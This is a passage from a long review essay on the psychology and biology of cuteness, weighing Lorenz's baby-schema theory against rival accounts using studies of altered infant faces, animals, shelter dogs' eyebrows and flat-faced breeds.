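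Defenders of Lorenz can point to the sizes of these effects, and Ohashi and Nittono conclude that appearance is the dominant factor. But their comparison supports Lorenz less than it seems to, because a stuffed panda differs from a pillow in far more than its proportions. It also has a face and represents an animal. A toy crocodile with small eyes and a long snout might have produced the same gap. The experiment shows that appearance matters much more than a stranger's touch, but it doesn't show which features of appearance are responsible.

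A stronger reply from Lorenz's defenders is that "cute" and "kawaii" may each cover several responses, as "sweet" covers both sugar and kindness. Someone who calls an earring cute may mean only that it is small and pretty. If, among the things people call cute, only those with infant features make people want to give care, Lorenz's theory would explain that response, and the appeal of earrings would need a different theory. Nittono would then have to show that sweets and babies evoke the same feeling, not just the same word. He would also need to specify which relationships make a thing kawaii, since otherwise almost any effect of context could be taken as support for his account.

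### Innateness and other primates

Kawaguchi and Waller accept that people find certain infant features cute, but they question whether the response is innate, as Lorenz thought, and whether humans share the mechanism behind it with other animals.

Studies of children leave open whether the response to cuteness is learned. In one study, preschool children judged the cuteness of humans, chimpanzees, rabbits, dogs and cats of various ages much as adults did. Borgi and colleagues found that exaggerated infant features affected the cuteness ratings and gaze of children aged 3 to 6. *Children aged 7–9 prefer cuteness in baby faces* (Saxton, Pollet and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar preference in older children. These children are too young to be parents, which suggests that the response does not come from having looked after a baby. But they may have learned it from picture books, toys and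 cartoons, or from hearing adults coo over babies, since even three-year-olds have had plenty of exposure to these.

The behaviour of younger children, who have had less time to learn, does not fit the simplest version of Lorenz's theory. Infants of 3.5 and 6 months looked longer at an adult face than at an infant face shown beside it. Studies disagree about when children begin to prefer infants to adults. One found the preference at ages 7 to 10, while another found it only at 13 or 14 in girls and two years later in boys.

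The results for infants are weaker evidence against Lorenz than they may seem. A six-month-old has good reason to watch adults, because it depends on them for food and safety, and it has no reason yet to care for a baby. An innate response can also develop late, as sexual attraction does. And the infants chose between a baby and an adult, not between a cuter and a less cute baby.

But if an innate response can appear at any age, its early appearance in preschool children is not strong evidence for innateness either. The most direct test, raising children without babies, dolls or pictures of them, would be unethical. On present evidence, the response could be innate, learned, or innate but strengthened by experience.

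Studies of other primates could show whether the response is older than humanity. Some primates like looking at infants. Common marmosets learned to press a lever to see a replica of a two-day-old marmoset. When researchers let animals look freely at pictures of their own species, Campbell's monkeys, Japanese macaques, Barbary macaques and chimpanzees all looked longer at infants than at adults, though bonobos did not. But in tests like the dot-probe task, where infant faces often capture human attention, those faces did not speed up the responses of Japanese macaques or chimpanzees.

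None of this shows that infant proportions are the cause. In many primate species, infants have a different coat or skin colour from adults. One influential theory is that this colouring encourages other group members to help care for them. In an eye-tracking study, chimpanzees spent much less time looking at infant faces after researchers removed the infant colouring. Another study varied the colour and shape of chimpanzee faces separately, from average infant to average adult. Colour had more influence than shape on whether chimpanzees treated a face as young or old.

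Female rhesus macaques preferred newborn colouring in one study but not in another, perhaps because one used real infants that the researchers had dyed and the other used altered pictures. Looking at an infant is also not the same as caring for it. Kawaguchi and Waller know of no study that has tested whether the features people find cute attract attention or care within any other species.

Young apes do have many of these features. Researchers who measured the faces of humans, chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans found that infants of all five species had relatively large, low eyes and short, round faces. But growth alone could explain this, because the eyes and brain develop earlier than the rest of the face. *On 'Cuteness'*, a philosophical essay with almost the same title as Kringelbach's review, similarly argues that babies need big heads because they rely on big, complicated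 brains early in life, regardless of whether adults find them cute.

The argument from growth is a problem for Lorenz's belief that babies' cheeks evolved as a signal. It is less of a problem for his account of the adult response, because adults could have evolved to respond to features that babies had for other reasons. His theory also does not require chimpanzees and people to respond to the same features, because releasing mechanisms often differ between species. If chimpanzees rely on colour and people on shape, each species may have its own cue.

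*The interaction engine* (2022), a paper on the evolutionary basis of language, suggests that humans came to respond so strongly to shape through a process like the one the biologist Ronald Fisher proposed for the peacock's tail. Parents who prefer cuter babies invest more in them, and those babies pass on both their looks and their parents' preference, so each strengthens the other over the generations. Humans share child care more widely than chimpanzees do, and human mothers are more likely to abandon an infant, so a cute face may have helped human babies more. The proposal would explain a uniquely human sensitivity, but only if cute looks and the preference for them are both heritable and cuter infants survived more often.

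### What the accounts predict

Kittens are a poor test of these accounts because they have infant features and also play, learn and seek contact. The accounts' predictions differ more clearly for things that have only some of these qualities. Some of the predictions below are the researchers' own, and others are inferences from their theories.

| Account | Animals | Cartoons | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
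| Infant features release a wish to care (Lorenz) | An animal of any age looks cute if it has the right proportions, even when it is still and alone. | Larger heads and eyes make a character cuter, up to a point. | Infant features make an object cute and make people want to look after it. |
| Investment in learners (Garsmeur and Baumard) | Curious, playful animals look cutest, and people want to train and play with them. | An eager, naive character can be cute with adult proportions. | A robot that tries and fails looks cuter than one that works perfectly. |
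| Social engagement (Sherman and Haidt) | Sociable animals look cutest, and people see more of a mind in them. | Cute characters seem to have more thoughts and feelings than plain ones. | People talk to cute objects and treat them as company. |
| Appraisal of a relationship (Nittono) | An animal looks cuter to someone who feels close to it. | A familiar, well-loved character looks cuter than a similar new one. | Sweets and accessories can be cute without any infant features. |

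The table omits Kawaguchi and Waller because they question the origin of the response, and a learned response to infant features could spread to the same animals, cartoons and products as an innate one. Their doubts do suggest that, if the response is uniquely human, a puppy's proportions could make people want to look after it without affecting how adult dogs treat it.

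## Which features make a face look cute

People might find a baby cute because of its facial proportions, or simply because they recognise it as a baby. Researchers can test this by altering the proportions of one baby's face. Every version is plainly a baby, so if only recognition mattered, all of them should look equally cute. Researchers can also give an adult's face some of a baby's proportions. If the proportions matter, the adult should look cuter, even though nobody mistakes the face for a baby's.

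### Early studies of drawings and photographs

In 1977 Sternglanz, Gray and Murakami asked people to rate line drawings of an infant's face. According to Maier's *The Relationship between Perceived Attractiveness and Infant Facial Features* (1983), the researchers varied one thing at a time, in five to ten equal steps: the height of the features on the face, the width of the eyes, the height of the eyes, both eye measurements together, or the size of the iris. In every case people preferred values near the middle of the range to those at the ends. They also tended to prefer large eyes to small ones, and a large forehead with a small chin to the reverse.

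Some of the drawings had proportions more extreme than those of real infants, which may be why people did not prefer the largest values. The drawings also could not show whether people liked the large forehead or the small chin, because moving the features down the face produces both.

Hildebrandt and Fitzgerald turned to photographs, at first with little success. In a pilot study reported in *Adult Responses to Infant Cuteness* (Hildebrandt, 1976), 43 people chose the cuter baby from pairs drawn from 22 photographs. Hildebrandt checked 11 characteristics in each of two age groups, and only one of the 22 correlations was significant, about as many as chance would produce. When asked how they chose, people mentioned facial expression and eyes most often (32 times each), then hair (22) and fatness (19). They mentioned facial proportions only nine times, although people do not always know what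 influences their judgements.

With 11 photographs in each age group, the pilot could have detected only strong relationships. In 1979 Hildebrandt and Fitzgerald had 196 students rate 60 photographs of infants aged 3 to 13 months. Together, 14 facial measurements accounted for about half the variation in cuteness. Cuter infants tended to have larger foreheads and pupils, shorter and narrower noses, thinner lips, and a narrower lower face. In Maier's more detailed account, pupil size predicted cuteness but eye height and width did not, although later papers often summarise the result as a preference for large eyes.

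"About half" probably overstates how much these features matter. If each photograph counts as one case, 14 measurements unrelated to cuteness would still account for about 24% of the variation by chance (14 divided by 59). A correlation also doesn't show that these features make a face look cute, since babies with small noses might happen to have nicer hair.

### Altering photographs of real infants

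In *Baby Schema in Infant Faces Induces Cuteness Perception and Motivation for Caretaking*, Glocker, Langleben and colleagues (2009) dealt with this by changing the features themselves. They took 40 of Hildebrandt and Fitzgerald's photographs, all of white infants aged 7 to 13 months, and scaled each head to be 500 pixels long. They drew one line through the inner corners of the eyes and another down the middle of the face, then measured the distances between landmarks such as the corners of the mouth and the tip of the chin.

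They reduced these distances to six measures: the width of the face and five ratios. One ratio describes how low the eyes sit by comparing the "forehead", meaning everything above the eye line, with the face below it. The others give the width of the eyes, nose and mouth relative to the face, and the length of the nose relative to the head.

To turn each measure into a score, the researcher subtracts the average for the 40 infants and divides by the standard deviation. For the nose and mouth, the researcher then reverses the sign, so a positive score always means more baby schema. The table shows the calculation for an invented infant, using the real averages.

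| Measure | Average (standard deviation) | Invented infant | Score | Value needed for a score of +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face width | 317.4 pixels (14.0) | 300 pixels | −1.24 | 331.4 pixels |
| Forehead ÷ face below the eye line | 130.8% (10.8) | 278 ÷ 222 = 125.2% | −0.52 | 141.6% |
| Eye width ÷ face width | 18.5% (0.9) | 57 ÷ 300 = 19.0% | +0.56 | 19.4% |
| Nose length ÷ head length | 14.8% (0.9) | 75 ÷ 500 = 15.0% | −0.22 | 13.9% |
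| Nose width ÷ face width | 24.3% (1.6) | 69 ÷ 300 = 23.0% | +0.81 | 22.7% |
| Mouth width ÷ face width | 28.4% (2.1) | 90 ÷ 300 = 30.0% | −0.76 | 26.3% |

The six scores average −0.23, so this infant has slightly less baby schema than usual. Like most of the real infants, it has mixed features, with fairly large eyes and a narrow nose but also a narrow face and a wide mouth.

The researchers then used image-editing software to shift every feature in the same direction, never more than two standard deviations from the average. Their "high" faces scored +1.0 on average and their "low" faces −1.1. To bring each of the invented infant's features to +1, an editor would widen the face by 31 pixels, each eye from 57 to about 64 pixels, and the nose from 69 to 75 pixels. The nose would still be narrower relative to the face than before. For a low version at −1.1, the editor would shrink each eye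 to about 53 pixels but could leave the face's width alone, because it is already narrow enough.

Glocker and colleagues made high and low baby schema versions of 17 infants' faces, for a total of 51 faces including the originals. They recruited 122 students and, after exclusions, analysed ratings from 106, whose average age was 19. Of these, 62 rated how cute each infant was, and the other 44 rated how much they would like to take care of it. Each face stayed on the screen for four seconds, and both scales ran from 1 to 5.

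### What the students preferred

Participants rated the high faces cutest and the low faces least cute, with the originals in between. All three differences were significant (*p* < 0.001 for each), and women's and men's ratings did not differ significantly. The wish to give care followed the same order overall, but the sexes differed. Women wanted to look after the high infants more than the originals (*t* = 4.7), while men showed no significant difference between the two (*t* = 0.8).

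Dividing each *t* by the square root of the number of raters makes these results comparable by expressing them in standard deviations of the difference between a rater's two scores. Moving from the original to the high version raised the wish to give care by 0.94 among the 25 women and 0.18 among the men. Moving from the low version to the original raised it by 1.54 among women and 1.24 among men. With only 19 men, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of the high versions on them. But both sexes responded strongly to the loss of infant features, much as the mothers in Endendijk's study did.

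Recognising a baby cannot by itself explain these results, because the same 17 babies appear in all three versions. But the researchers told the students that they would see each infant in several versions, so the students may have guessed the purpose of the study, which could have exaggerated the differences.

The experiment also tested only part of Lorenz's list. Glocker and colleagues left out chubby cheeks, which Lorenz considered especially important, and the curve of the forehead, because they had no adequate way to measure either from a photograph. They included the nose and mouth, which Lorenz did not list. They changed all six measures together, so their results cannot show which ones mattered.

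### Changing only the eyes

Almost every description of baby schema includes large eyes, but eye size alone predicts cuteness poorly when researchers compare different faces. Yao, Dai and colleagues tested whether changing the eye size of a single face affects its cuteness in *Eye Size Affects Cuteness in Different Facial Expressions and Ages* (2022). They took photographs of five adults and five infants, each with a positive, a neutral and a negative expression, and made the eyes 15% larger or smaller. In one experiment, 24 students chose the cuter of two pictures of the same person. In another, they rated all 90 pictures from 1 to 7.

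Small eyes made faces less cute, but large eyes did not make them significantly cuter than the originals in either experiment. In the second, the comparison between large and unaltered eyes gave a *p* value of 1.00. According to the paper's abstract, faces with large eyes looked cuter than both other versions, but the paper's statistics do not support this claim.

The size of the change may explain part of this. A 15% enlargement is about three standard deviations of infant eye width by Glocker and colleagues' measurements, well outside the limit they set for their own alterations. Yao and colleagues checked that the enlarged eyes still looked natural, but the eyes may have been larger than the best size, as in some of Sternglanz's drawings. This would explain why an effect of eye size is hard to find among ordinary babies, since few have eyes small enough to make them look less cute.

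Expression affected cuteness more than eye size did. When students compared pictures of the same infant, the effect size (partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1) was 0.85 for expression and 0.43 for eye size. Faces with positive expressions looked cutest and those with negative expressions least cute, whatever the size of the eyes. The eye-size effect varied slightly with expression in the first experiment, but small eyes lowered cuteness with every expression. Infants looked cuter than adults overall, and the effect of eye size did not differ significantly between them.

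### The problem of choosing features in advance

Many later studies have adopted Glocker and colleagues' method, and some have applied it to animals. Kawaguchi and Waller's main objection to the method is that researchers decide beforehand which features to measure. Those features may not be the ones that distinguish real infants, and researchers may leave out others that make a face cute. For example, researchers who change only the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of a face cannot find out whether the chin matters.

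In *Preference for Cute Infants Does Not Depend on Their Ethnicity or Species*, Golle, Probst and colleagues (2015) applied Glocker and colleagues' measurements to faces that people had already rated as cute or less cute. The measurements differed as expected between cute and less cute white infants, but not between cute and less cute African infants or puppies, although the gap in rated cuteness was about the same for all three groups. Since the measurements are based on photographs of white infants, they may describe what makes those infants cute but miss what people respond to in other faces.

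In data-driven studies, researchers mark many points on each face, collect ratings, and work out which differences in shape go with cuteness, rather than choosing the features in advance. Almanza-Sepúlveda, Dudin and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the morphological and emotional correlates of infant cuteness*, marked 206 points on each of 72 infant faces and collected ratings from 108 women without children. According to Kawaguchi and Waller, the cuter faces had a wider forehead, a smaller chin, round chubby features and a big smile. The first three fit Lorenz's description of a baby's head fairly well. The smile is not on his list, and a study that altered only proportions would have missed it.

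Nittono, Ohashi and Komori (2022), in *Creation and Validation of the Japanese Cute Infant Face (JCIF) Dataset*, started from photographs of 80 Japanese six-month-olds. They made one average of the ten faces that 200 people had rated cutest and another of the ten rated least cute. They then made 50 new faces from the remaining babies and produced two versions of each, with the shape shifted 50% towards one average or the other. When 587 other people saw both versions together, they picked the one shifted towards the cute average as cuter 88% of the time. Because the 50 faces came from babies not used in either average, this is good evidence that people agree on a cute shape and that it carries over to new faces.

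Again, reducing cuteness had more effect than increasing it. With averaged faces, changing the shape to be less cute lowered ratings by 0.57 points on a 7-point scale, and an equal change in the other direction raised them by 0.35. Men in their twenties chose the expected face 75% of the time, compared with 92% for women of the same age. The students in Yao and colleagues' study were mostly men with an average age of about 25, so the study may have underestimated the effect of eye size on people in general.

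Averaging faces together seems to make the result cuter. The ten least cute babies had a mean rating of 3.15, but the face made by averaging them scored 3.78 with a second group of raters, higher than 19 of the 50 new faces. Lorenz's list does not account for this effect, which researchers also find when people judge the attractiveness of adults. A weakness of the method is that two averaged faces differ in every feature at once, so comparing them cannot show which differences people respond to.

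### Low-set features and the forehead

In *Examination of morphological traits of children's faces related to perceptions of cuteness*, Komori, Teraji and colleagues (2022) tried to find which features matter without choosing them in advance. They marked 80 points on the faces of 96 Japanese children aged 3 and 4, and used a statistical method to find the main ways the faces varied. Three patterns accounted for 64.5% of the variation. These were roughly how high the eyes and mouth sat, how wide the face was from cheekbones to jaw, and how tall the forehead was.

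Forty students each rated 60 artificial faces that combined these patterns in different amounts. As each student rated the faces, a computer model estimated their preferences and used them to choose the last 15. The cutest face had low-set eyes, a small chin, a narrow jaw and a fairly small forehead. It lay within one standard deviation of the average on all three patterns, so here too people did not favour the extremes.

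The small forehead seems to contradict Lorenz because researchers have measured foreheads in different ways. Komori and colleagues measured up to the hairline, while Glocker and colleagues' "high forehead" meant that the eyes sat low on the head. Both studies found that low-set eyes are cute. Komori and colleagues' result does conflict with that of Hildebrandt and Fitzgerald, who also measured to the hairline but found that taller foreheads were associated with cuteness. Hildebrandt and Fitzgerald's infants were at least two years younger, and the features that make a face cute may change as a child grows. Measuring to the hairline also doesn't capture well the bulging forehead that Lorenz described, which is easier to see from the side.

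### Separate features or the whole face

Komori and colleagues also compared two models for predicting a student's ratings. A standard model, which adds up the effects of the three patterns, predicted the exact rating 28% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A more flexible model, which allows the effect of one pattern to depend on the others, did so 34% of the time. This suggests that the features work partly in combination, but the flexible model may instead have done better because it also allows for a best value in the middle of a range.

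An experiment with upside-down faces gave a different result. Turning a face upside down makes it harder to take in as a whole but leaves its separate parts visible. In an online experiment with 299 adults, Kuraguchi and Nittono found that turning an infant's face upside down hardly changed how cute it looked. According to a news item from JST, Japan's science and technology agency, this means that people judge cuteness from the parts. That would fit Lorenz's view that people respond to separate signs. But an upside-down baby is still easy to recognise as a baby, so the result doesn't rule out that people find the face cute because they recognise it as a baby's.

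### How far the features work without a baby

Data-driven studies of children's faces only partly address Kawaguchi and Waller's objection. They show which shapes make one child look cuter than another, but not whether those shapes distinguish infants from adults, which requires measuring both. Kawaguchi and Waller cite measurements in which an eye was 19% as wide as the face in human infants and 17% in adults, so at least relatively large eyes are a real infant feature.

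In 1981 Alley redrew the outlines of heads with a formula that imitates how the skull changes shape as a child grows. Maier reports that people found the drawings cuter the more infantile the head shape became. In 2012 Little used the measured difference between babies' and adults' faces to make photographs of babies, adults and cats look more infantile or more adult. Kawaguchi and Waller report that the infantile versions were cuter, by a similar amount for all three. This is the best evidence that infantile features make a face cuter on their own, because an adult with slightly infantile proportions is still obviously an adult.

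A more babyish face does not always look cuter. Nittono and colleagues cite a study in which people rated very infantile faces as less cute, and Komori and colleagues cite earlier work in which exaggerating infant traits did not reliably make a child's face cuter. If people judged cuteness only by how sure they were that they were looking at a baby, they should always rate the most infantile face as the cutest.

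Recognizing a face as a baby's may still make it look cuter. In Yao and colleagues' second experiment, the difference between infants and adults had a larger effect on cuteness (0.50) than eye size did (0.25). The infants differed from the adults in many features besides their eyes, so the larger effect could come from those features, from recognizing a baby, or from both. A researcher could separate these explanations by showing people the same ambiguous face and telling some that it belongs to an infant and others that it belongs to a small adult.

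## Animals

Kittens are infants, but people did not evolve to raise them. If infant features trigger caregiving wherever they appear, the changes that make a human baby's face cuter should also make a kitten or an adult cat look cuter. If people respond mainly because they recognise a human baby, the same changes should have little effect on how cute either animal looks.

### Altering the faces of babies, dogs and cats

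In *Baby schema in human and animal faces induces cuteness perception*, Borgi, Cogliati-Dezza and colleagues (2014) tested how children aged 3 to 6 respond to baby schema in human and animal faces. They collected 20 photographs each of human infants, human adults, puppies, adult dogs, kittens and adult cats, and took Glocker and colleagues' measurements from all 120 faces. They chose four faces of each kind and made a "high" and a "low" version of each, relative to the average for that kind of face. They based the direction of every change on human infants, so a "high" kitten had a wider face, a higher forehead, bigger eyes, and a smaller nose and mouth.

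In the first experiment, 50 British children saw the two versions of a face side by side for six seconds while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. They looked longer at the high versions (*p* = 0.026), and the species made no detectable difference (*p* = 0.85). But the preference came mainly from the adult faces. When the pair showed a baby, a puppy or a kitten, the children did not look significantly longer at either version. Perhaps small children miss subtle differences between faces that are all babyish. The researchers also suggest that the children may have looked longer at baby-faced adults because such faces were unfamiliar and surprised them.

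In the second experiment, 32 other children and 58 students rated single faces from 1 (not cute) to 5 (very cute). The researchers first asked each child what "cute" meant and kept only those who clearly understood the word. Common answers were "pretty", "small" and "fluffy".

| Face | Children, high version | Children, low version | Students, high version | Students, low version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
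| Human adult | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Human infant | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Adult dog | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Puppy | 3.8 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Adult cat | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Kitten | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.9 |

Overall, the high versions scored higher (*p* = 0.001), but the effect was small, averaging 0.2 points in both groups. It did not differ significantly between species (*p* = 0.19), although among the students the average gain was 0.4 points for human faces and 0.1 for dogs and for cats. With four faces of each kind, the study could easily have missed a real difference between species. It therefore shows that the features have some effect beyond human faces, but not that the effect is equally strong.

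The kind of animal mattered much more than the alterations. The children gave adult dogs with reduced infant features a higher score (3.7) than human babies with exaggerated ones (3.5). Borgi and colleagues conclude that infant features only partly explain the appeal of animals. Experience may also matter, because the alterations had a larger effect on pet owners. Borgi and Cirulli review evidence that people prefer animals that resemble or are closely related to humans. In their own study, kindergarten children preferred mammals and birds to invertebrates.

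While rating the faces, the children looked mostly at the eyes, and for longer in the high baby schema versions. They looked less at the mouths of dogs and cats than at human mouths. This worried the researchers because a dog about to bite often bares its teeth, and children under seven are most at risk of serious bites.

### Whose infant features?

This study's measurements raise a question about how the editing changed the animals' faces. The table gives the averages for unaltered faces, with every head scaled to 600 pixels long. Multiplying the first two columns gives the approximate width of one eye.

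| Face | Face width (pixels) | Eye width ÷ face width | Eye width (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human adult | 365 | 0.17 | 62 |
| Human infant | 392 | 0.19 | 74 |
| Adult dog | 436 | 0.12 | 52 |
| Puppy | 480 | 0.12 | 58 |
| Adult cat | 589 | 0.16 | 94 |
| Kitten | 688 | 0.15 | 103 |

Kawaguchi and Waller point out that relatively wide eyes distinguish human infants from adults but not puppies from adult dogs, and that kittens have relatively narrower eyes than adult cats. Suppose someone edits a photo of an average kitten, widening each eye from about 103 to 110 pixels. This raises the kitten's relative eye width by one standard deviation (0.01) to 0.16, the average for adult cats, so by this measure it looks more like a human baby but less like a kitten.

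The result depends on dividing by the width of the face. Kittens have very broad faces, and their eyes are larger than adult cats' eyes relative to head length. Rounding could also account for most of the gap between 0.15 and 0.16. The other five measures change in the same direction from adult to infant in all three species. Babies, puppies and kittens have wider faces than adults, lower-set eyes, shorter and narrower noses, and narrower mouths for the width of the face, though the mouth difference is tiny in dogs.

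The facial features that mark a human infant also mark a young dog or cat fairly well, because their faces grow in similar ways. Eye width relative to the face is the exception, so it can be used to test what people respond to. Widening a kitten's eyes should make it cuter if people respond to the proportions of a human baby, but not if they find kittens cute because they recognise them as young. Borgi and colleagues' ratings cannot settle the question, because the researchers altered the eyes along with the other features and the results were inconsistent. Children rated kittens with more pronounced infant features 0.3 points above those with less pronounced ones, while students rated them 0.1 points below.

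Little (2012), in *Manipulation of Infant-Like Traits Affects Perceived Cuteness*, came closer to a test by altering images of cats using the difference between human infants and human adults. The changes made the cats cuter without drawing on kittens, so the human cue evidently works on a cat. They may still have made the cats look younger as cats, since the two species change in many of the same ways as they grow. A comparison with cats altered towards the average kitten would show whether people prefer the look of a human baby or simply youth.

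As in Borgi and colleagues' study, the kind of face also had a large effect. Infants and cats were cuter than human adults.

### A shared standard for puppies and babies

*Sweet Puppies and Cute Babies* used the after-effects described earlier to test whether people judge the cuteness of animals and babies separately, even though they may respond to similar features in both. Golle and colleagues had 24 students rate babies' faces from 1 to 6 after looking at the cutest puppies from an earlier rating study, and again after looking at the least cute ones. The students first saw each of five puppies twice, for four seconds at a time, and then saw two more puppy pictures before each baby. The babies' average rating was 3.21 after the cute puppies and 3.36 after the less cute ones (*p* = 0.02).

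If looking at puppies changes how babies look to people afterwards, this suggests that judgements of puppies and babies share at least one step. If people had a separate sense of the average face for each, looking at puppies would shift only their sense of the average puppy face.

After-effects do not always transfer between species, which makes the result with puppies more informative. In an earlier study of human and monkey faces, Little and other colleagues found that the after-effect of looking at widely or narrowly spaced eyes stayed within a species. Golle and colleagues showed the puppies larger than the babies to rule out an effect of simple image features, such as the position of an edge.

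But the shared part seems small. When another 24 students looked at cute and less cute babies instead of puppies, their later ratings differed by 0.74 points (3.29 against 4.03), about five times the difference after puppies. Golle and colleagues expected a weaker effect across species and still take it as evidence of a common mechanism. An experiment with pretty and plain handbags would show whether the students had merely changed how they used the rating scale. If handbags had the same effect, puppies and babies might share only a general scale of how pleasant things look.

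### Hatchlings and macaques

Dogs and cats have lived with people for thousands of years, so their appeal might come partly from familiarity or breeding. Kruger used wild birds and reptiles instead in *Non-Mammalian Infants Requiring Parental Care Elicit Greater Human Caregiving Reactions*. He showed 172 American students photographs of eight newly hatched animals. Four came from species that care for their young: the least tern, ring-billed gull, emperor penguin and dwarf crocodile. The other four, the Australian brush turkey, Tabon megapode, black-headed duck and California alligator lizard, get no parental care. The young duck, for example, hatches in another bird's nest and leaves within hours.

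Kruger combined ratings such as "cute", "helpless" and "young" into a single score from 0 to 100. The four species that need care averaged 62, compared with 36 for the four that do not. Students also said they would be more likely to adopt a lost animal from the first group, at least temporarily (40 against 24). Recognition does not easily explain these differences, because only two students could identify the tern, which had the highest score (73), while 42% recognised the duck, which scored 35.

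If the result holds more widely, infant features are a rough guide to dependence even in animals only distantly related to humans. But the crocodile scored only 45, about the same as the brush turkey (44), so being a bird also helped. Kruger used one photograph of each species and did not measure the animals' proportions. Soft down or an appealing pose could have raised a score. The students answered hypothetical questions and did not think the animals shared their feelings. For example, their wish to hold or pet the penguin averaged 78, but they rated its enjoyment of being held at only 40.

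Kruger sees the results as support for Lorenz's idea that infants of different species evolved similar features because those features elicit care. Kawaguchi and Waller object that young gulls and crocodiles cannot have evolved to appeal to people, and that Kruger did not test whether the features affect gulls or crocodiles themselves. A chick's big head and large eyes may, like a baby's, simply reflect its early stage of development, which is also why it needs its parents.

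Clark, Butler and colleagues (2020), in *The importance of first impression judgements in interspecies interactions*, found no significant correlation between infantile facial features and perceived cuteness in adult Barbary macaques (−0.03, *p* = 0.91). They had expected macaques with more infantile faces to look cuter. The researchers asked 227 people to rate photographs of 17 macaques from a group that tourists visit in Morocco, and measured the animals' faces with a version of Glocker and colleagues' method. Participants rated macaques with more infantile faces as healthier and more female, but not significantly younger.

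All the macaques were adults, and Clark and colleagues suggest that their faces varied too little in age to show the effect. With only 17 faces, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.55 to 0.60, so the result is also compatible with a fairly strong link. But macaques with faces that were wide for their height did look less cute (−0.65), although Glocker and colleagues' scheme counts a wide face as infantile. They also looked more dominant and less trustworthy. The macaques that people found cute had behaved less aggressively when researchers watched them in the wild (−0.62), so the raters may have been judging which monkeys looked gentle.

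Measurements designed for human babies did not predict which animals people found cute, as was also the case with the puppies in Golle, Probst and colleagues' later study of hypothetical adoption and donation. People may also consider more than infant features, as they seem to have done with the macaques.

### Eyebrows and the rehoming of dogs

People's preferences can change a species if the animals they like are more likely to survive and breed. According to Borgi and Cirulli, dogs have shorter faces than wolves, and adult dogs still whine and seek attention as young wolves do. The usual explanation is that people bred the tamest animals, and the puppyish traits were a by-product. But people may also have taken better care of the animals that looked more like infants.

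Waller, Peirce and colleagues (2013), in *Paedomorphic Facial Expressions Give Dogs a Selective Advantage*, looked for a preference for paedomorphic (infant-like) expressions in adult dogs at four British animal shelters. They filmed bull-breed dogs for two minutes each as a stranger stood in front of the kennel, and counted how often each dog raised its inner eyebrows, which makes the eyes look larger. They then recorded how long each of 27 dogs waited for a new home. Dogs that raised their brows more often were rehomed sooner (correlation −0.50, *p* = 0.008). A curve fitted to the data predicts a wait of about 50 days for a dog that raised its brows 5 times, 35 days for 10 times and 28 days for 15.

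This is suggestive at best. The researchers tested a dozen possible predictors, and they say none of the correlations would remain significant after a standard correction for that many tests, which would require a *p* value of about 0.004. Adopters may also have been responding to apparent sadness rather than babyishness, since people raise their inner eyebrows when they are sad, and a dog that seems sad in a shelter may attract pity. Dogs that wagged their tails for longer waited longer for a home. That result is no stronger statistically, but it doesn't support the idea that adopters simply choose the friendliest dog.

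A few years later, some of the same researchers argued that this preference had changed dogs' anatomy. For *Evolution of facial muscle anatomy in dogs*, Kaminski, Waller and colleagues (2019) dissected the heads of six dogs and four grey wolves. The muscle that raises the inner eyebrow was well developed in the dogs, but the wolves had only a few fibres or a small tendon in its place. The team also observed 27 shelter dogs and nine wolves in front of a stranger for two minutes. The dogs raised their brows a median of 10 times, compared with twice for the wolves. The researchers proposed that people had favoured dogs with expressive eyebrows during the roughly 33,000 years since domestication began.

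Coyotes cast doubt on the idea that dogs evolved the muscle behind "puppy dog eyes" because people favoured it. Cunningham, Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Coyotes can do 'puppy dog eyes' too*, dissected ten coyotes and found the muscle well developed, although nobody has domesticated coyotes. African wild dogs also have it. The simplest explanation is that the common ancestor of all these animals had the muscle and grey wolves lost it. People may still have helped to preserve it in dogs, or favoured dogs that used it more, but the difference between dogs and wolves is no longer good evidence that they did.

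Dogs may not raise their brows to communicate with people. In *'Puppy Dog Eyes' Are Associated With Eye Movements, Not Communication*, Bremhorst, Mills and colleagues (2021) taught 21 pet dogs to wait for food or a toy, which came from either a person facing them or a machine. The dogs raised their brows more often when no person was there. Only 6% of the brow raises occurred without an eye movement, so the expression seems to be mostly a side effect of looking around. This weakens the case that the expression evolved as a signal, but adopters could still find it appealing.

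### The age at which puppies appeal most

Puppies, like human babies, look cutest after their most helpless stage. In 2018 the psychologist Clive Wynne and two colleagues asked 51 students to rate photographs of puppies' heads, taken from birth to seven months. The puppies were Jack Russell terriers, cane corsos and white shepherds, according to National Geographic. *ASU prof pinpoints optimal age of puppy cuteness* (2018), an article from Wynne's university, reports that their appeal peaked at about eight weeks, around when their mothers wean them.

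Weaning is a dangerous time for a dog without an owner. Wolves look after their young for up to two years, but dogs stop at around 6 to 11 weeks, according to Scientific American's report on the study. Many puppies outside human care die, more than 80% by some estimates. Wynne and his colleagues suggest that being most attractive to people at this age may have helped early dogs find someone to look after them, and may still help free-living dogs.

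The match in timing could be a coincidence. Puppies may reach the most appealing proportions at eight weeks simply because of how their skulls grow, and the study covered only three breeds. Wolf pups would make a useful comparison. If they also look cutest at eight weeks, even though their parents feed them for many more months, then domestication probably did not set the age. If their appeal peaks at another age, or hardly changes as they grow, the domestication explanation becomes more convincing.

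### Flat-faced breeds

Borgi and Cirulli write that breeders have exaggerated infant features in some breeds for appearance, often harming the animals' welfare. Pugs, French bulldogs and Pekingese have round heads, large eyes and very short muzzles. The cute dog in Lorenz's drawing is a Pekingese.

The features that make flat-faced dogs resemble babies can also cause health problems. A shorter skull leaves less room for the soft tissue of the nose and throat, which can block the airway, so many of these dogs struggle to breathe, especially in heat or during exercise. Their eyes sit in shallow sockets and are easily injured. Infant features are probably not the only reason people buy these breeds, since fashion and dog-show breed standards also influence their choices.

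The earlier calculation of when a broad response is beneficial counted only the drawbacks for the person who responds, not the harm to the animal. A pug's owner pays for the dog and its vet bills, but the dog cannot breathe properly. Natural selection would normally limit such a trait, because animals that struggle to breathe leave fewer offspring. Breeders remove that limit by choosing which dogs mate, and vets help by delivering puppies whose heads are too big for natural birth.

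## Cartoons, toys, cars and robots

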